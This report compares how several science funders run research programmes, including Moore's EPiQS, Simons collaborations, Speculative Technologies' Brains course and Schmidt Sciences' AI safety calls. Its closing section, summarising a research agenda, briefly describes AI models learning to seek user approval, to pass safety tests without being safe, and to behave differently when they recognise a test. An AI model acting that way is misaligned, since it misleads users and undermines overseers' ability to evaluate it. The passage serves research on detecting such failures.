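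Researchers in the field, including grantees, also told the evaluators that EPiQS could have supported about 50% more people without lowering its standard. EPiQS is based on the observation that breakthroughs usually come from a few very talented scientists, but nobody can predict which ones. If so, the foundation should want to fund as many of these scientists as it can afford, including some at less famous universities, whom it tends to miss because it focuses on past achievements.

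Cosentino, Foster and Klebanov report in *Evaluating Basic Science Investments* (2017) that at least one private funder of basic research already compares the scientists it supports with those it turns down. Moore could do the same, but the scientists it chooses, like those Leap chooses, would probably have done better than the rejected ones even without the funding.

### EPiQS in 2026

In 2018 the foundation renewed EPiQS for six years with another $95 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *What a Top Science Funder is Learning From Its Deep Dive*. The Moore Foundation's web page for the initiative, *Uncharted ground in condensed matter systems offers immense opportunity*, reports that EPiQS had granted $178.7 million and would issue no new calls for proposals in 2025.

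The calls resumed in 2026. In February the foundation invited applications from scientists who make quantum materials, according to a UC Santa Cruz notice to its faculty. A second UC Santa Cruz notice, *Open Call* (2026), followed in May. It was for up to eight Experimental Investigators, who would each receive $1.8 million to $2 million over six years. That is $300,000 to $333,000 a year, compared with $360,000 in the first phase, and prices have risen a good deal since then.

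The two budgets add up to $185 million, which leaves about $6 million after the grants already made. Eight investigators would cost at least $14.4 million, so the foundation has probably committed more money to EPiQS than it announced in 2018. Six-year awards made in 2026 would run until about 2032, nearly two decades after the first award.

### How far the staff direct the research

Moore's staff have less control than DARPA's programme managers. They choose a field and the people, and decide what the field lacks. In EPiQS they decided that American physics needed more people who could make samples, and in MMI that marine microbiology needed genetic tools. These decisions influenced the direction of research, but the scientists chose their own questions and could change them.

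Moore is mostly further from DARPA on the other features of the ARPA model. Its science initiatives have goals that only specialists can judge. It can close an initiative, but its accounts of MMI and EPiQS describe no go/no-go milestones for single grants, and the freedom to change direction would make such milestones hard to enforce. The funding has an end date, but that date can move. No buyer is waiting for the results, so the users are other scientists, and the closest equivalent to a transition is another funder taking over support.

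Most of these differences suit basic research, where it is hard to define a final test of success. But loose control within an initiative makes the decision to renew or close it more important, because the foundation has almost no other chance to respond to poor results.

### What leaving did to the field

RTI warned that closing EPiQS in 2019 without a successor could undo much of its effect. Almost everyone RTI asked, including people without grants and managers at federal agencies, thought researchers would see the closure as a "vote of no confidence" in quantum materials. Young scientists and other funders might then have turned to other fields. The NSF and the Department of Energy had made quantum materials a priority but had little new money for them.

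The foundation left marine microbiology because it thought other funders had taken over, but stayed in quantum materials, where they had not. It gave a similar reason for closing its Data-Driven Discovery Initiative, which supported data science in the natural sciences. Outside evaluators found that funding for the subject had shifted a great deal in five years, so the foundation spent the remaining money on securing what it had built and planned to close the initiative in 2021. Leaving a field once others support it is a sensible rule for a funder that wants to start work others will continue.

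Moore also made the end of MMI easier for the people who depended on it. They had at least two years' notice. In May 2019 the foundation gave Woods Hole $611,018 to keep MMI's data usable for 27 months, a period that would have ended at about the time the initiative closed. MMI's data appear in BCO-DMO, a public archive for ocean research, so scientists who never had a Moore grant can still use them. The genomes and genetic tools also outlast the funding, though somebody has to maintain the tools.

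Moore's total spending in the area probably changed little. MMI cost more than $250 million over 17 years, or about $15 million a year, and the symbiosis initiative has a budget of about $16 million a year for nine years. Woods Hole received $600,000 under the new theme in April 2020, and the Moore Foundation's *Symbiosis in Aquatic Systems Initiative Request for Proposals* (2026) still invited proposals from pairs of investigators. The change therefore hurt mainly the marine microbiologists who do not work on symbiosis, and it may have led others to describe their work as symbiosis when they might have preferred to study something else.

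Established scientists could cope with the loss of Moore funding. Virginia Armbrust, an oceanographer at the University of Washington, told Inside Philanthropy that Moore's support had let her "dream big" and try new sequencing technology that others would not have paid for. She also had money from Simons, the NSF and NASA, and she thought her record under Moore would help her win more grants. Most EPiQS grantees drew no more than half of their research budgets from the initiative. Postdocs and technicians are more at risk, since a laboratory that loses a third of its money will usually cut staff before the professor's salary. Nobody seems to have published a study of what happened to MMI's junior researchers after 2021.

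A departing funder also cannot count on other funders to stay. The Simons Foundation was one of the new funders that made Moore comfortable about leaving, and it offered postdoctoral fellowships in the same field. Its page *Simons Postdoctoral Fellowships in Marine Microbial Ecology* now lists them as closed.

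## The Simons Foundation's research collaborations

The Simons Foundation gives scientists more control than Moore does. Moore's staff choose a field and decide what it lacks, while at Simons a group of scientists proposes the question and one of them directs the work. Jim Simons, a mathematician, and his wife Marilyn set up the foundation in 1994 to support mathematics and basic science. It introduced the Simons Collaborations in 2012, and UH Foundation, the University of Hawaii's fundraising body, counts 25 of them across mathematics, the physical and life sciences, neuroscience and autism research.

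### The terms of an award

The current call for collaborations in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science closes on October 29, 2026. Carleton University's *Simons Foundation*, a guide for applicants, gives the main terms:

- A collaboration can receive up to $2 million a year for four years, including overheads.
- The foundation reviews the scientific impact at the end of the four years and can add up to three more.
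- The director must have tenure, or something equivalent, at an American or Canadian university. The other lead scientists need a tenured or tenure-track post but can work in any country.
- Teams begin with a letter of intent, and only those the foundation invites can send a full proposal.

In the previous round, the foundation planned to start awards ten months after the deadline for letters, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Two Open Calls* (2025). That is about three times as long as Wellcome Leap says it needs. The foundation expected to choose no more than three teams. It let scientists sign any number of letters, but it now limits each person to two letters and one full proposal. This should make it harder for a few well-known people to appear in a large share of the applications.

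Collaborations in other fields can be larger. The foundation has set aside $8 million a year for one to three new collaborations in ecology and evolution. UH Foundation describes a version of these that lasts ten years, with a review at year five.

If 17 scientists share $2 million a year, each gets only about $118,000, roughly a third of what Moore gave each experimental physicist in the first phase of EPiQS. The Simons money can pay for postdocs, students, travel and a month of summer salary, according to Grantable's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences Grant*, a grants website's copy of a recent call. Theorists don't need much equipment, so $118,000 may be enough for a professor and one or two junior researchers to work on the shared question.

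### What changes when a scientist is in charge

The foundation makes the director responsible for setting the scientific agenda and for "deciding on research directions and personnel", according to the University of Guelph's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and Physical Sciences 2020*, which reproduces that year's call. These duties resemble those of a DARPA programme manager, who works for the funder and picks the teams after writing the goal. A Simons director, however, is one of the funded researchers and arrives with a question and a team already in place.

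As a result, applicants choose the standard by which they will be judged. The foundation asks for a topic that a significant new development has opened up, where an answer would clearly be a major milestone, and for initial goals by which it can measure progress. The best argument for letting scientists choose is that they probably know better than any foundation which questions in their field are ready for an answer. But they also have a reason to promise something they are sure to deliver, or something so broad that nobody could say they had failed. Competition between proposals should discourage safe promises more than broad ones, because a grand question can look impressive in a proposal.

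Directors can change the team, but removing anyone must be awkward, because the members are colleagues whom the director recruited and some of them will later review the director's papers. The foundation made the power more explicit in a sister programme at SFARI, its autism research initiative, where the director could change both the membership and each member's funding.

The foundation has few people who could intervene midway through a collaboration. The Simons Foundation's *2025 Annual Meeting* (2025) lists six staff in the mathematics and physical sciences division: two senior executives and four people who handle programmes, events and administration. They also run fellowships and travel grants and support more than 30 institutes. Their main chance to end a collaboration is the decision whether to extend it. Under the 2020 rules, the foundation made its evaluation at the fourth annual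 meeting, a two-day event that the director helped to organise. SFARI kept closer control of its collaborations, since its own scientists took part in the meetings and continued support depended on SFARI's judgement of their progress.

According to Grantable, the foundation will not consider funding after year seven. A fixed limit lets a funder leave without calling the work a failure or declaring the field finished, as Moore had to do with marine microbiology. The two older collaborations described below each lasted about eight years, so the foundation must have extended both, and its limit seems to be slightly flexible.

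### Hidden Symmetries and Fusion Energy

The Simons Collaboration on Hidden Symmetries and Fusion Energy began in 2018 with the practical aim of designing better fusion reactors. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which on Earth requires a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at about 100 million degrees Celsius. Reactors use magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls.

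The best-known design, the tokamak, is shaped like a doughnut and gets part of its magnetic field from an electric current in the plasma. Because the field also holds the current in place, a small disturbance can reinforce itself. A stellarator avoids this by producing the whole field with twisted coils outside the plasma. But the twisting destroys the doughnut's symmetry, and in most twisted fields some particles drift outwards and escape.

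Physicists have known of a possible remedy since the 1980s, a field with quasisymmetry. The direction of such a field changes from place to place, but its strength stays the same along certain curves around the doughnut, so particles stay confined almost as well as if the doughnut were perfectly symmetrical. Quasisymmetry is the hidden symmetry in the collaboration's name. The equations are so complicated that nobody knew whether a design could come close enough to quasisymmetry to be useful.

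*Bringing the Power of the Sun to Earth* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how the group brought together plasma physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists who at first could not understand one another. Georg Stadler, a mathematician at New York University, recalls that the mathematicians had to admit every half hour that they were lost. Three members, Lise-Marie Imbert-Gérard, Elizabeth Paul and Adelle Wright, began a dictionary of terms, which grew into a textbook that several universities now use in graduate courses. The group also met in person several times a year, ran online talks every two weeks and held summer schools.

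The mathematicians contributed better methods of optimisation, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a design and checks whether each change improved it. Designers had usually found a good magnetic field first and then looked for coils to produce it. The best field may need coils that are very hard to build, so Stadler's group proposed solving for both at once and showed that this had some benefit. The team put its methods into SIMSOPT, a free software package.

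Matt Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, and Paul then showed in one of the collaboration's main papers that a design could achieve quasisymmetry very precisely. David Bindel, a Cornell computer scientist who succeeded Amitava Bhattacharjee of Princeton as director, says researchers once had to work very hard to produce a single plausible design and now have databases of thousands.

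Other people are already using this work. The start-up Proxima Fusion has adopted a design by one of the collaboration's graduate students. Experimental groups in Munich and at Columbia University are designing stellarators with its tools, and the Simons Foundation is paying for a tabletop stellarator at Hampton University in Virginia. Eight stellarator start-ups took part in a research meeting in Japan in 2024, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *TCP Annual Briefing SH TCP 2024*. *Overview of the Helios Design* (2025), from the American company Thea Energy, describes a power plant that relies on quasi-axisymmetry, a type of quasisymmetry. That idea is much older than the collaboration, so its use in Helios does not show that the company got it from the collaboration.

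The foundation published its account as the funding was ending, and nearly everyone it quotes was a member of the collaboration. Rogerio Jorge, a member, says SIMSOPT has "completely revolutionized the field". He may be right, but outsiders would be better judges. The uptake by companies is stronger evidence, because a company loses money if it picks a bad design. Even so, the collaboration doesn't account for all the interest in stellarators. Wendelstein 7-X, a large experimental stellarator in Germany, was producing record results in the same period and would have attracted investors anyway. No one has yet built a stellarator that produces more energy than it uses. Bhattacharjee expects one within 10 to 12 years, though he jokes that he may be too optimistic about fusion.

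This was cheap by the other funders' standards. Seven years at $2 million a year would cost $14 million, less than a third of the budget of a typical Wellcome Leap programme. The results also spread easily, because designs and free software are easy to copy, students took what they knew with them, and companies had a commercial reason to pick up the work. Under the 2020 rules, companies could not receive any of the money, so payment does not explain their interest. In a field without start-ups, equally good designs might never have been built.

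Hidden Symmetries fits Pasteur's quadrant well because it needed new mathematics for a practical use. A DARPA manager could have written its central question as a milestone, because specialists can calculate how far a proposed magnetic field departs from quasisymmetry. The scientists reached that goal without a manager, which suggests that a precise question can partly replace one.

### It from Qubit

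It from Qubit, which ran from 2015 to 2023, had no practical use in view. It brought together physicists who study gravity and researchers in quantum information, the theory behind quantum computers. John Preskill, a Caltech physicist and founding member, gave a dinner speech at the final conference, which Preskill (2023), in *It from Qubit*, reproduces. He lists four questions from the original proposal:

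- Does spacetime emerge from entanglement, the quantum link between separate particles?
- Do black holes have interiors?
- What is the information-theoretical structure of quantum field theory, the framework for describing particles and forces?
- Can quantum computers simulate all physical phenomena?

These questions are important, but nobody could write a go/no-go milestone for whether black holes have interiors. Preskill says the group made remarkable progress and that its members now share a language of new concepts. Judged only by whether it answered its questions, the collaboration fell short, since he also says its members still lack a complete answer about the inside of a black hole and don't know what space is made of.

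That would be too harsh, because the foundation also had a more modest aim. The Simons Foundation's *It From Qubit* describes the two fields as separate communities with significant barriers between them, and the foundation paid for the collaboration partly to improve communication. There is better evidence that it met this aim. In *Computer scientists crash the Solvay Conference*, Aaronson writes that the conversation about quantum information has spread to many leading string theorists, and credits the intellectual success of "It from Qubit". Aaronson is a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, and he may mean the research idea as much as the grant. Community-building was an aim from the outset here, unlike in Grand Challenges, so it is fair to count it.

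It is uncertain how much of this the foundation's money caused. In 2007 Preskill and Patrick Hayden wrote a paper connecting black holes with quantum information after they happened to share an office at a month-long workshop. In 2014 three physicists showed that a leading theory of gravity works like an error-correcting code, when few researchers understood both subjects. So the fields were already merging before the foundation paid for anything. The foundation probably made such meetings more frequent and gave young researchers a reason to learn both subjects, which is harder to measure than a new result. It could learn more by asking the teams whose full proposals it rejected whether they collaborated anyway.

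Preskill's history also suggests that managing this kind of research tightly is risky. Much of the progress before 2015 came from arguments about black hole firewalls, a proposal that most of the group believed was wrong. A manager who stopped work on ideas that specialists thought were mistaken would have ended the firewall research.

### The physics of learning

In September 2025 the foundation applied the same format to artificial intelligence, starting the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation under Surya Ganguli of Stanford University. According to the Simons Foundation, the collaboration has the standard budget and length. The announcement lists 17 members, including Yann LeCun of New York University and Lenka Zdeborová of EPFL, a Swiss university. OneNeuro (2025), a neuroscience group at Johns Hopkins University, puts the number at 22. The team may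 have added members since the announcement, which the rules allow.

Engineers can build neural networks that write and reason, but they cannot explain how the networks do it. The collaboration plans to study these networks as physicists study other complicated systems, by looking for simple laws that describe how many small parts behave together. In particular, it wants to know how the structure of the training data, the network's design and the learning process combine to produce abilities such as reasoning. Physics has already contributed two early neural networks, the Hopfield model and the Boltzmann machine.

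In Stanford University's *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*, Ganguli argues that universities should do this work because they can do it openly, and because even the companies that develop AI do not fully understand how it learns or reasons. The collaboration aims to understand AI, not specifically to make it safer. A theory that could predict what a model will learn would help people trying to prevent dangerous behaviour, though it could equally help companies build more capable models.

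So far its goals look more like those of It from Qubit than those of Hidden Symmetries. *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI* (Papageorgiou, 2025) describes the aim as a unified scientific understanding of how AI systems learn, reason and create. It would be hard to agree on when anyone had achieved that. But AI systems allow sharper tests than black holes do. The team could publish a prediction of what a network will learn from a given dataset, then train the network and compare.

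The timetable may be a bigger problem. The foundation will first decide whether to extend the work around 2029, and by then the leading models will probably be very different from those of 2025. Ganguli's power to change the research directions therefore matters more here than such power did in the study of black holes, where the object of study stays the same.

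## Speculative Technologies and the training of programme managers

Wellcome recruited two former heads of DARPA to build Leap, but there are too few such people for every foundation to do the same. Speculative Technologies, the smallest of the six funders, has tried to increase the supply of programme leaders. It began as a private version of ARPA for materials and manufacturing, and since 2024 it has also run a course for scientists who want to lead directed programmes, whoever funds them.

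### A private ARPA

In his launch announcement, Reinhardt describes how he spent his career looking for the right place to build new technology. His doctorate, on an electromagnetic device that would let a robot crawl around the outside of a space station, convinced him that universities reward new ideas more than working systems. NASA, where he spent his summers, built things but had to justify them to Congress. He then joined Magic Leap, an augmented-reality headset start-up, and he thinks its investors' expectations forced bad short-term design decisions. His own company, which planned to help old people at home with remotely operated robots, faced the same pressure. He saw a similar problem in venture capital, where investors had to satisfy their own investors.

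Ben Reinhardt studied DARPA and then laid out his plan for a private equivalent in a 278-page paper. The paper attracted donors, according to a press report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. When Speculative Technologies launched in February 2023, its first backers were the payments entrepreneur Patrick Collison, the software company Protocol Labs, the Sloan Foundation and Schmidt Futures. The founders of Schmidt Futures now fund AI safety research through Schmidt Sciences.

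Speculative Technologies exists to fill a gap between universities and companies. It argues that universities can't hire engineering teams, while start-ups and large companies avoid work that may fail or that competitors could copy. Some technologies need too much research for a start-up and too much engineering for a single university laboratory. Reinhardt chose materials and manufacturing because so many other technologies depend on them.

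Much of the evidence for this gap is Reinhardt's own experience, and technologies that nobody developed leave little trace. Some independent evidence supports him, such as RTI's finding that physics departments were reluctant to hire people who make quantum materials. The stellarator work that Simons funded reached start-ups, but as designs and software, whereas a new manufacturing process usually needs machines and people who know how to run them. The argument is therefore stronger in the fields Reinhardt chose than it would be in computing.

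Reinhardt made Speculative Technologies a nonprofit because inventors rarely keep much of the value they create. He cites a study that found companies captured only 2% of the social benefits of their innovations. His favourite example is the transistor, which Bell Labs licensed openly, so that other companies could use it to build computers. But a nonprofit has no paying customers to tell it when its work isn't useful. It also has no obvious source of lasting income, and Reinhardt admitted at the launch that this was a very difficult question.

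### Five-year programmes on a small budget

A Speculative Technologies programme begins with a person and an idea. The organisation's *Program Lead Job Description* offers the manager $10,000 a month for nine months of full-time work. By the end, the manager should have a network of people who want to help and a detailed roadmap that sets out what work has to happen first, who should do it and why nobody is doing it already. If the plan is good enough, the manager may stay for up to five years to carry it out. This lets the organisation test an idea cheaply, spending $90,000 on pay before it has to decide whether to go ahead.

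The full programmes last five years and have four phases. Speculative Technologies lists four of them:

| Programme | Manager | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon to Chemicals | Quentin Dudley | Take enzymes out of living cells and use them to turn sugar or carbon dioxide into chemicals that now come from oil |
| Impossible Fibers | Tim McGee | Copy the way living things make materials such as spider silk |
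| Nanomodular Electronics | Michael Filler | Make tiny electronic components separately, then print them into custom circuits |
| Molecular Additive Manufacturing | Chris Wintersinger | Build materials from nanoscale blocks in exact patterns, for uses such as catalysts and water filters |

The organisation's home page gives no numbers or deadlines for these aims. The managers' roadmaps may be more precise, and it would be easy to set a test for some of the programmes, such as whether they can print a working circuit of a certain size at a certain cost. The case for Nanomodular Electronics starts from the price of transistors. Speculative Technologies' *Program Manager*, the programme's description, puts this at roughly $10 billion per kilogram, thousands to millions of times the price of drugs, and proposes making transistors in bulk as chemical companies make drugs. Price by weight exaggerates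 the problem, since a transistor weighs almost nothing and one chip can hold billions of them. The better argument is that only a few very expensive factories can make advanced chips, so small custom orders are hard to place.

Molecular Additive Manufacturing was under way by the launch. In an online question-and-answer session at the time, *AMA*, Reinhardt (2023) said the organisation was using folded DNA as a template for placing tiny building blocks. Even with full funding, a five-year programme that began at the launch would run until about 2028, so it is too early to judge the results. It is also unclear whether any of the four programmes has had the money to run in full. Speculative Technologies' *Spectech Lessons and Updated Hypotheses from 2024* admits that one-off programmes in materials and manufacturing were harder to fund than the organisation had expected.

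A year before the launch, in a January 2022 memo listed by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Reinhardt urged the government to fund research organisations instead of projects. According to the version in the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, philanthropists care about their legacy and want to fund things that last, so they are wary of research organisations whose results anyone can use. This is a particular problem for the ARPA model, because every programme is supposed to end.

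Speculative Technologies' shortage of money changes how the ARPA model works. DARPA has roughly $35 million a year for each of its programme managers, so a manager whose programme has been approved can afford several rival teams. At Speculative Technologies, a manager with a good roadmap may still have to convince outside donors. Those donors can refuse or offer to fund only the part they like, which gives them some of the control that the model is supposed to give the manager. A manager who is still raising money also has a reason to keep quiet about a project that ought to stop. If there is money for only one team, nobody can tell whether a failure was caused by the team or the method.

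In 2023 Reinhardt recommended materials and manufacturing research as a use for anything from $1 million to $100 million, and said that pooling money usually helps more than funding projects under $100,000. A larger pool could pay a team of about five for two or three years, or guarantee one person ten years of funding.

The organisation has also come to doubt the ARPA model's basic reliance on outside performers. In both 2024 and 2025 it concluded that working only with them is "severely limiting", probably because most of the available performers are universities, which it was trying to bypass. Speculative Technologies' *Spectech Lessons and Updated Hypotheses from 2025* proposes a physical home for ambitious researchers who don't fit elsewhere. A laboratory would let the organisation hire engineers directly, but permanent staff and rent would make it harder to close one line of work and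 start another.

### Brains

In April 2023, Speculative Technologies applied to Gitcoin, a funding platform for public goods, with a plan to mentor a small group of "field strategists" for nine months (Speculative Technologies, 2023). The following January it instead launched Brains, a larger, part-time course that takes 15 weeks and admits 16 people at a time. Brains is separate from the BRAINS initiative at ARPA-H, a US government health research agency.

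Donors have funded Brains specifically. OSV (2023), an investment company that also gives grants, supported the launch of the first cohort. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists a $250,000 grant for the course, made on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. Open Philanthropy later added $750,000 over two years (*Speculative Technologies Research Program Training 2024*, 2024). At 16 places a year, the second grant comes to about $23,000 a place, though the full cost may be higher because there were other donors.

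About 100 people apply to the course each year, according to a Speculative Technologies project brief, so roughly one in six gets in. Five of the 16 fellows in the first cohort (January to April 2024) dropped out, as did one in the second (February to May 2025). The organisation may have become better at choosing or teaching fellows, but with groups this small the improvement could easily be chance.

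Fellows learn how to design a programme, manage scientific teams and, above all, pitch to funders and employers. Each writes a two-page proposal and prepares a presentation, and the first cohort finished with a demo day for possible backers. Reinhardt wrote part of the teaching material with Joshua Elliott. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Coordinated Research Programs* includes a shorter version of their steps, which begin with finding out what a field already knows and who works in it. Renaissance helps wealthy donors choose science projects and runs a similar course, the Big if True Science accelerator.

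Fellows must also decide what kind of organisation their idea needs. Reinhardt gave three examples from the first cohort to Arbesman, in *The Orthogonal Bet*, a podcast whose host advises Speculative Technologies:

- One fellow wanted better endpoints for drug trials, so that companies could drop weak drugs before testing them on patients. Many companies and laboratories would have to take part, so this suited an ARPA-style programme.
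- Another wanted to build a machine that tests large numbers of materials quickly. The engineers and programmers would need to work in the same room, which suited a focused research organisation, a single team that exists to build one tool.
- A third wanted to make nuclear power stations cheaper with construction methods that other industries already use. The programme would collect the data that the US nuclear regulator needs before it can approve them.

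The nuclear project aims for the regulator's approval, so it dealt with the adoption gap from the start, unlike the Gates Foundation's work on heat-resistant vaccines.

The 2025 fellows came from a wide range of fields. Speculative Technologies' *Meet the 2025 Brains Fellows* introduces Alina Chan, a biologist and co-author of a book on the origin of the Covid-19 virus, who is building an atlas of research that could cause pandemics. She hopes that governments and funders will use it to track and regulate that research. The atlas needs cooperation from many institutions more than it needs an invention, so it differs from a typical DARPA programme. Another fellow, Blake Courter, who founded the engineering software company SpaceClaim, is building open-source design tools that work better with modern data science.

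### What fifteen weeks can teach

Most of DARPA's programme managers are new to the job when they arrive, so the job can clearly be learned. Planning is probably the easiest part to teach. The Heilmeier questions fit on one page, and a fellow who has had to answer them in front of critics will write a better proposal. But DARPA's managers work on their plans full-time for months, among colleagues who have done the same, while fellows have fifteen part-time weeks, which can be enough for a good first draft.

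The later parts of the job are harder to practise. A programme manager has to notice that a team is failing, decide whether the method or the people are at fault, and take money away from someone who may be a friend. Fellows have no teams and no budget, so the course can only describe these decisions. The emphasis on pitching makes sense for people who need money, but it may attract people who are good at persuading donors and lack the talent for stopping projects.

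Speculative Technologies also works with current programme managers. It is helping ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to write a public library of advice on running programmes, and is setting up one-to-one mentoring for ARIA's programme directors. Mentoring suits harder decisions better than written advice does, because directors can bring real problems from their own teams.

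Even if the course teaches little, it could help funders choose programme managers, which even DARPA finds hard. Brains staff watch 16 people design programmes for several months and rate them as they go, so they should learn more than they would from an interview. If those ratings raised the share of outstanding recruits from roughly 30%, as at DARPA, to 50%, a foundation that hired five managers would cut its chance of finding no outstanding ones from about one in six to about one in thirty. Speculative Technologies could test the ratings by comparing them with what the fellows do later.

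### Fellows without a funder

The main aim is for a graduate to get the programme funded or to take a job at an agency or foundation that can fund it. If neither happens, Reinhardt hopes the demo day will at least interest well-connected people in the idea.

Neither route is reliable. *Who Funds Misfit Research?*, a supplement to a handbook for research leaders, says this kind of work has no default funder. Support may come from philanthropists who start an institute, DARPA competitions, venture capitalists, or online groups that pool cryptocurrency for research on ageing. A fellow therefore has to find a different mixture of backers for each idea. In 2025 the American ARPA agencies also had hiring freezes and high staff turnover, which must have made the jobs harder to get.

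By the end of 2025, Speculative Technologies had changed its view of the main problem. It started Brains believing that funders had few ways to find people who could lead programmes, but its lessons from 2025 include the conclusion that such programmes are "bottom-of-the-funnel limited". In sales, the bottom of the funnel is where an interested person finally buys, so this presumably means that there are now more promising people and plans than money to carry them out. If so, training more managers will mostly produce more unfunded proposals.

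Renaissance Philanthropy advises funders to begin by choosing one or a few people to explore an area, even if somebody else later runs the programme. This order is more useful because the money is available before the manager starts planning. A foundation could combine this with Brains by promising in advance to pay some graduates for a design period. On the terms that Speculative Technologies offers its own managers, nine months' pay for all 15 people who finished the 2025 course would have cost $1.35 million, about 3% of the cost of a typical Wellcome Leap programme. The foundation would still need a much larger sum to fund the best plans.

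### Checking whether the course works

The organisation judges Brains by "how many fellows are leading coordinated research programs two years after completing Brains". Reinhardt chose this measure because the programmes could take decades to matter and, unlike start-ups, which have a sale price, there is no agreed way to score them. The measure is easy to check, but it is a proxy. It would count a fellow who runs a bad programme and miss one who sensibly gave up on an idea that didn't work. It also depends on how many jobs and grants are available, which the course can't control.

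The first cohort reached the two-year mark in April 2026, and the second will reach it in May 2027. Speculative Technologies tracks what its first graduates are doing, but it does not appear to have published how many lead programmes or how much money they have raised.

Speculative Technologies has proposed an outside evaluation of its course by a student at the University of Pennsylvania's Fels Institute of Government. The student would interview at least half the fellows from the first two cohorts, estimate the course's effect and suggest improvements, and the organisation would share the report with its funders. No finished study appears to be public. Interviews should show which parts of the teaching helped, but graduates still looking for backers have little reason to criticise an organisation that introduces them to donors.

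Estimating the effect would require a comparison group, and Speculative Technologies could use the applicants it turned down, probably around 170 people over the first two years. It keeps their CVs and proposals, so the student could look up how many now lead programmes. As with Leap's rejected teams, that comparison would favour the people who were chosen. A lottery would be fairer, and the organisation could run one by picking 32 strong applicants and drawing lots for the 16 places. One year's draw would detect only a big effect. If two of the 16 who lost the draw were leading programmes two years later, at least nine of the 16 winners would have to be doing so for the difference to be statistically significant. Three years of draws would put 48 people in each group, with little extra work beyond keeping in touch with those who missed out.

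## Schmidt Sciences and its AI safety programmes

Of the six funders, Schmidt Sciences is the most directly relevant to AI safety. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded it in 2024, but AI2050, its fellowship for AI researchers, began in 2022. Schmidt Futures, the couple's earlier philanthropy, announced the fellowship's second group of senior fellows. Wikiwand's *Schmidt Sciences*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, still lists Schmidt Futures as the parent organisation.

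Schmidt Sciences runs AI2050, which funds individual researchers, alongside newer programmes on AI safety. For the safety programmes, it publishes a research agenda and invites proposals that fit.

### AI2050

Eric Schmidt and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, conceived and co-chair AI2050, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (2025). They ask fellows to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, and to say which problems people must have solved along the way.

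In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences named 28 fellows, 21 of them early in their careers, who will share more than $18 million over three years (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). The previous cohort had 25 fellows and up to $12 million over two years (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). Both come to about $6 million a year, so the increase in the total comes mostly from the longer funding period.

Almost any AI research could answer the 2050 question. One 2025 fellow is building an AI chemist, and another a system that can reason about history. Surya Ganguli, who directs the Simons collaboration on the physics of learning, has a fellowship to develop theories of how large models reason and learn.

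Some fellows do work on safety. Francis Bach of Inria, the French computer science institute, was among the 28 named in October 2026. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, he will develop an outside audit to determine when an AI system has enough evidence to act and when it should defer. Sahar Abdelnabi, who works in Tübingen, will study how to keep AI agents from trusting one another too much.

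Choosing people to fund suits such an open question, but it leaves no way to tell whether AI2050 as a whole is succeeding. Schmidt Sciences reports that fellows published more than 100 papers and posters in one year and created Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI models. The number of papers is as weak a measure of success here as it was for Moore's quantum materials programme.

### The first safety round

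The safety work started small. In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects that would share $10 million, or about $370,000 each. The $10 million was a fifth of a typical Wellcome Leap programme's budget, split among more than twice as many teams as started Q4Bio. The projects were meant to produce practical methods for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to make them less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused.

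The grantees held differing views of AI. They included Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural network research; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who sits on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, offered the teams computing power, and OpenAI gave them access to its models.

It is unclear how much of this the projects have delivered. Most results will appear in the grantees' own papers over several years, and the announcement set no deadline for producing the methods and no test they should pass. Outsiders would learn more from a list of each project's tools and their users than from a count of papers.

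A second round followed under a new name, the Science of Trustworthy AI. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 from it to study when language models reason towards a conclusion they already favour, as people often do. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* also lists Maksym Andriushchenko under this programme, and he then won an AI2050 fellowship in 2026, so the funder can reach the same researcher by choosing projects and by choosing people.

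### The 2026 agenda

Schmidt Sciences took part in three calls for proposals on AI safety in 2026:

| Call | Deadline | Size of each grant | Length | Decisions due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science of Trustworthy AI | 17 May | Tier 1: up to $1M. Tier 2: $1M to $5M or more | 1–3 years | Summer 2026 |
| AI interpretability pilot | 26 May | $300,000 to $1M | 1–3 years | Summer 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety, with four partners | 8 August | Up to $300,000, or up to $1M | 1–2 years | Autumn 2026 |

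The first is the broadest. Schmidt Sciences says it is most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier, where it gives priority to projects that are the lead scientist's main work. A $5 million grant over three years would be about $1.7 million a year, close to what the Simons Foundation gives an entire collaboration.

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out the research agenda behind the call. It compares developing frontier models to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power and hope good properties will emerge. The agenda has three aims.

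The first aim is to characterise misalignment, the gap between what an AI system does and what people intended, and to forecast when it will happen. One cause is that developers train a model towards the wrong objective. A subtler cause is that several behaviours can satisfy the same training objective, and the model learns one that nobody wanted. For example, a model trained to be helpful may learn to win the user's approval, and a model that has to pass safety tests may learn only to pass tests. These behaviours look helpful and safe during training, and the difference shows only when conditions change. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to work out why a model learns one behaviour rather than another, and to find early signs that predict failures before a model is in use.

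The second aim is to develop measurements and interventions that still work in new situations. A good safety test has to measure what it claims to measure, predict how a model will behave in real use, and stay informative after developers train models to do well on it. This is hard, partly because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. For interventions, Schmidt Sciences wants methods that change what a model learns, not merely what it says.

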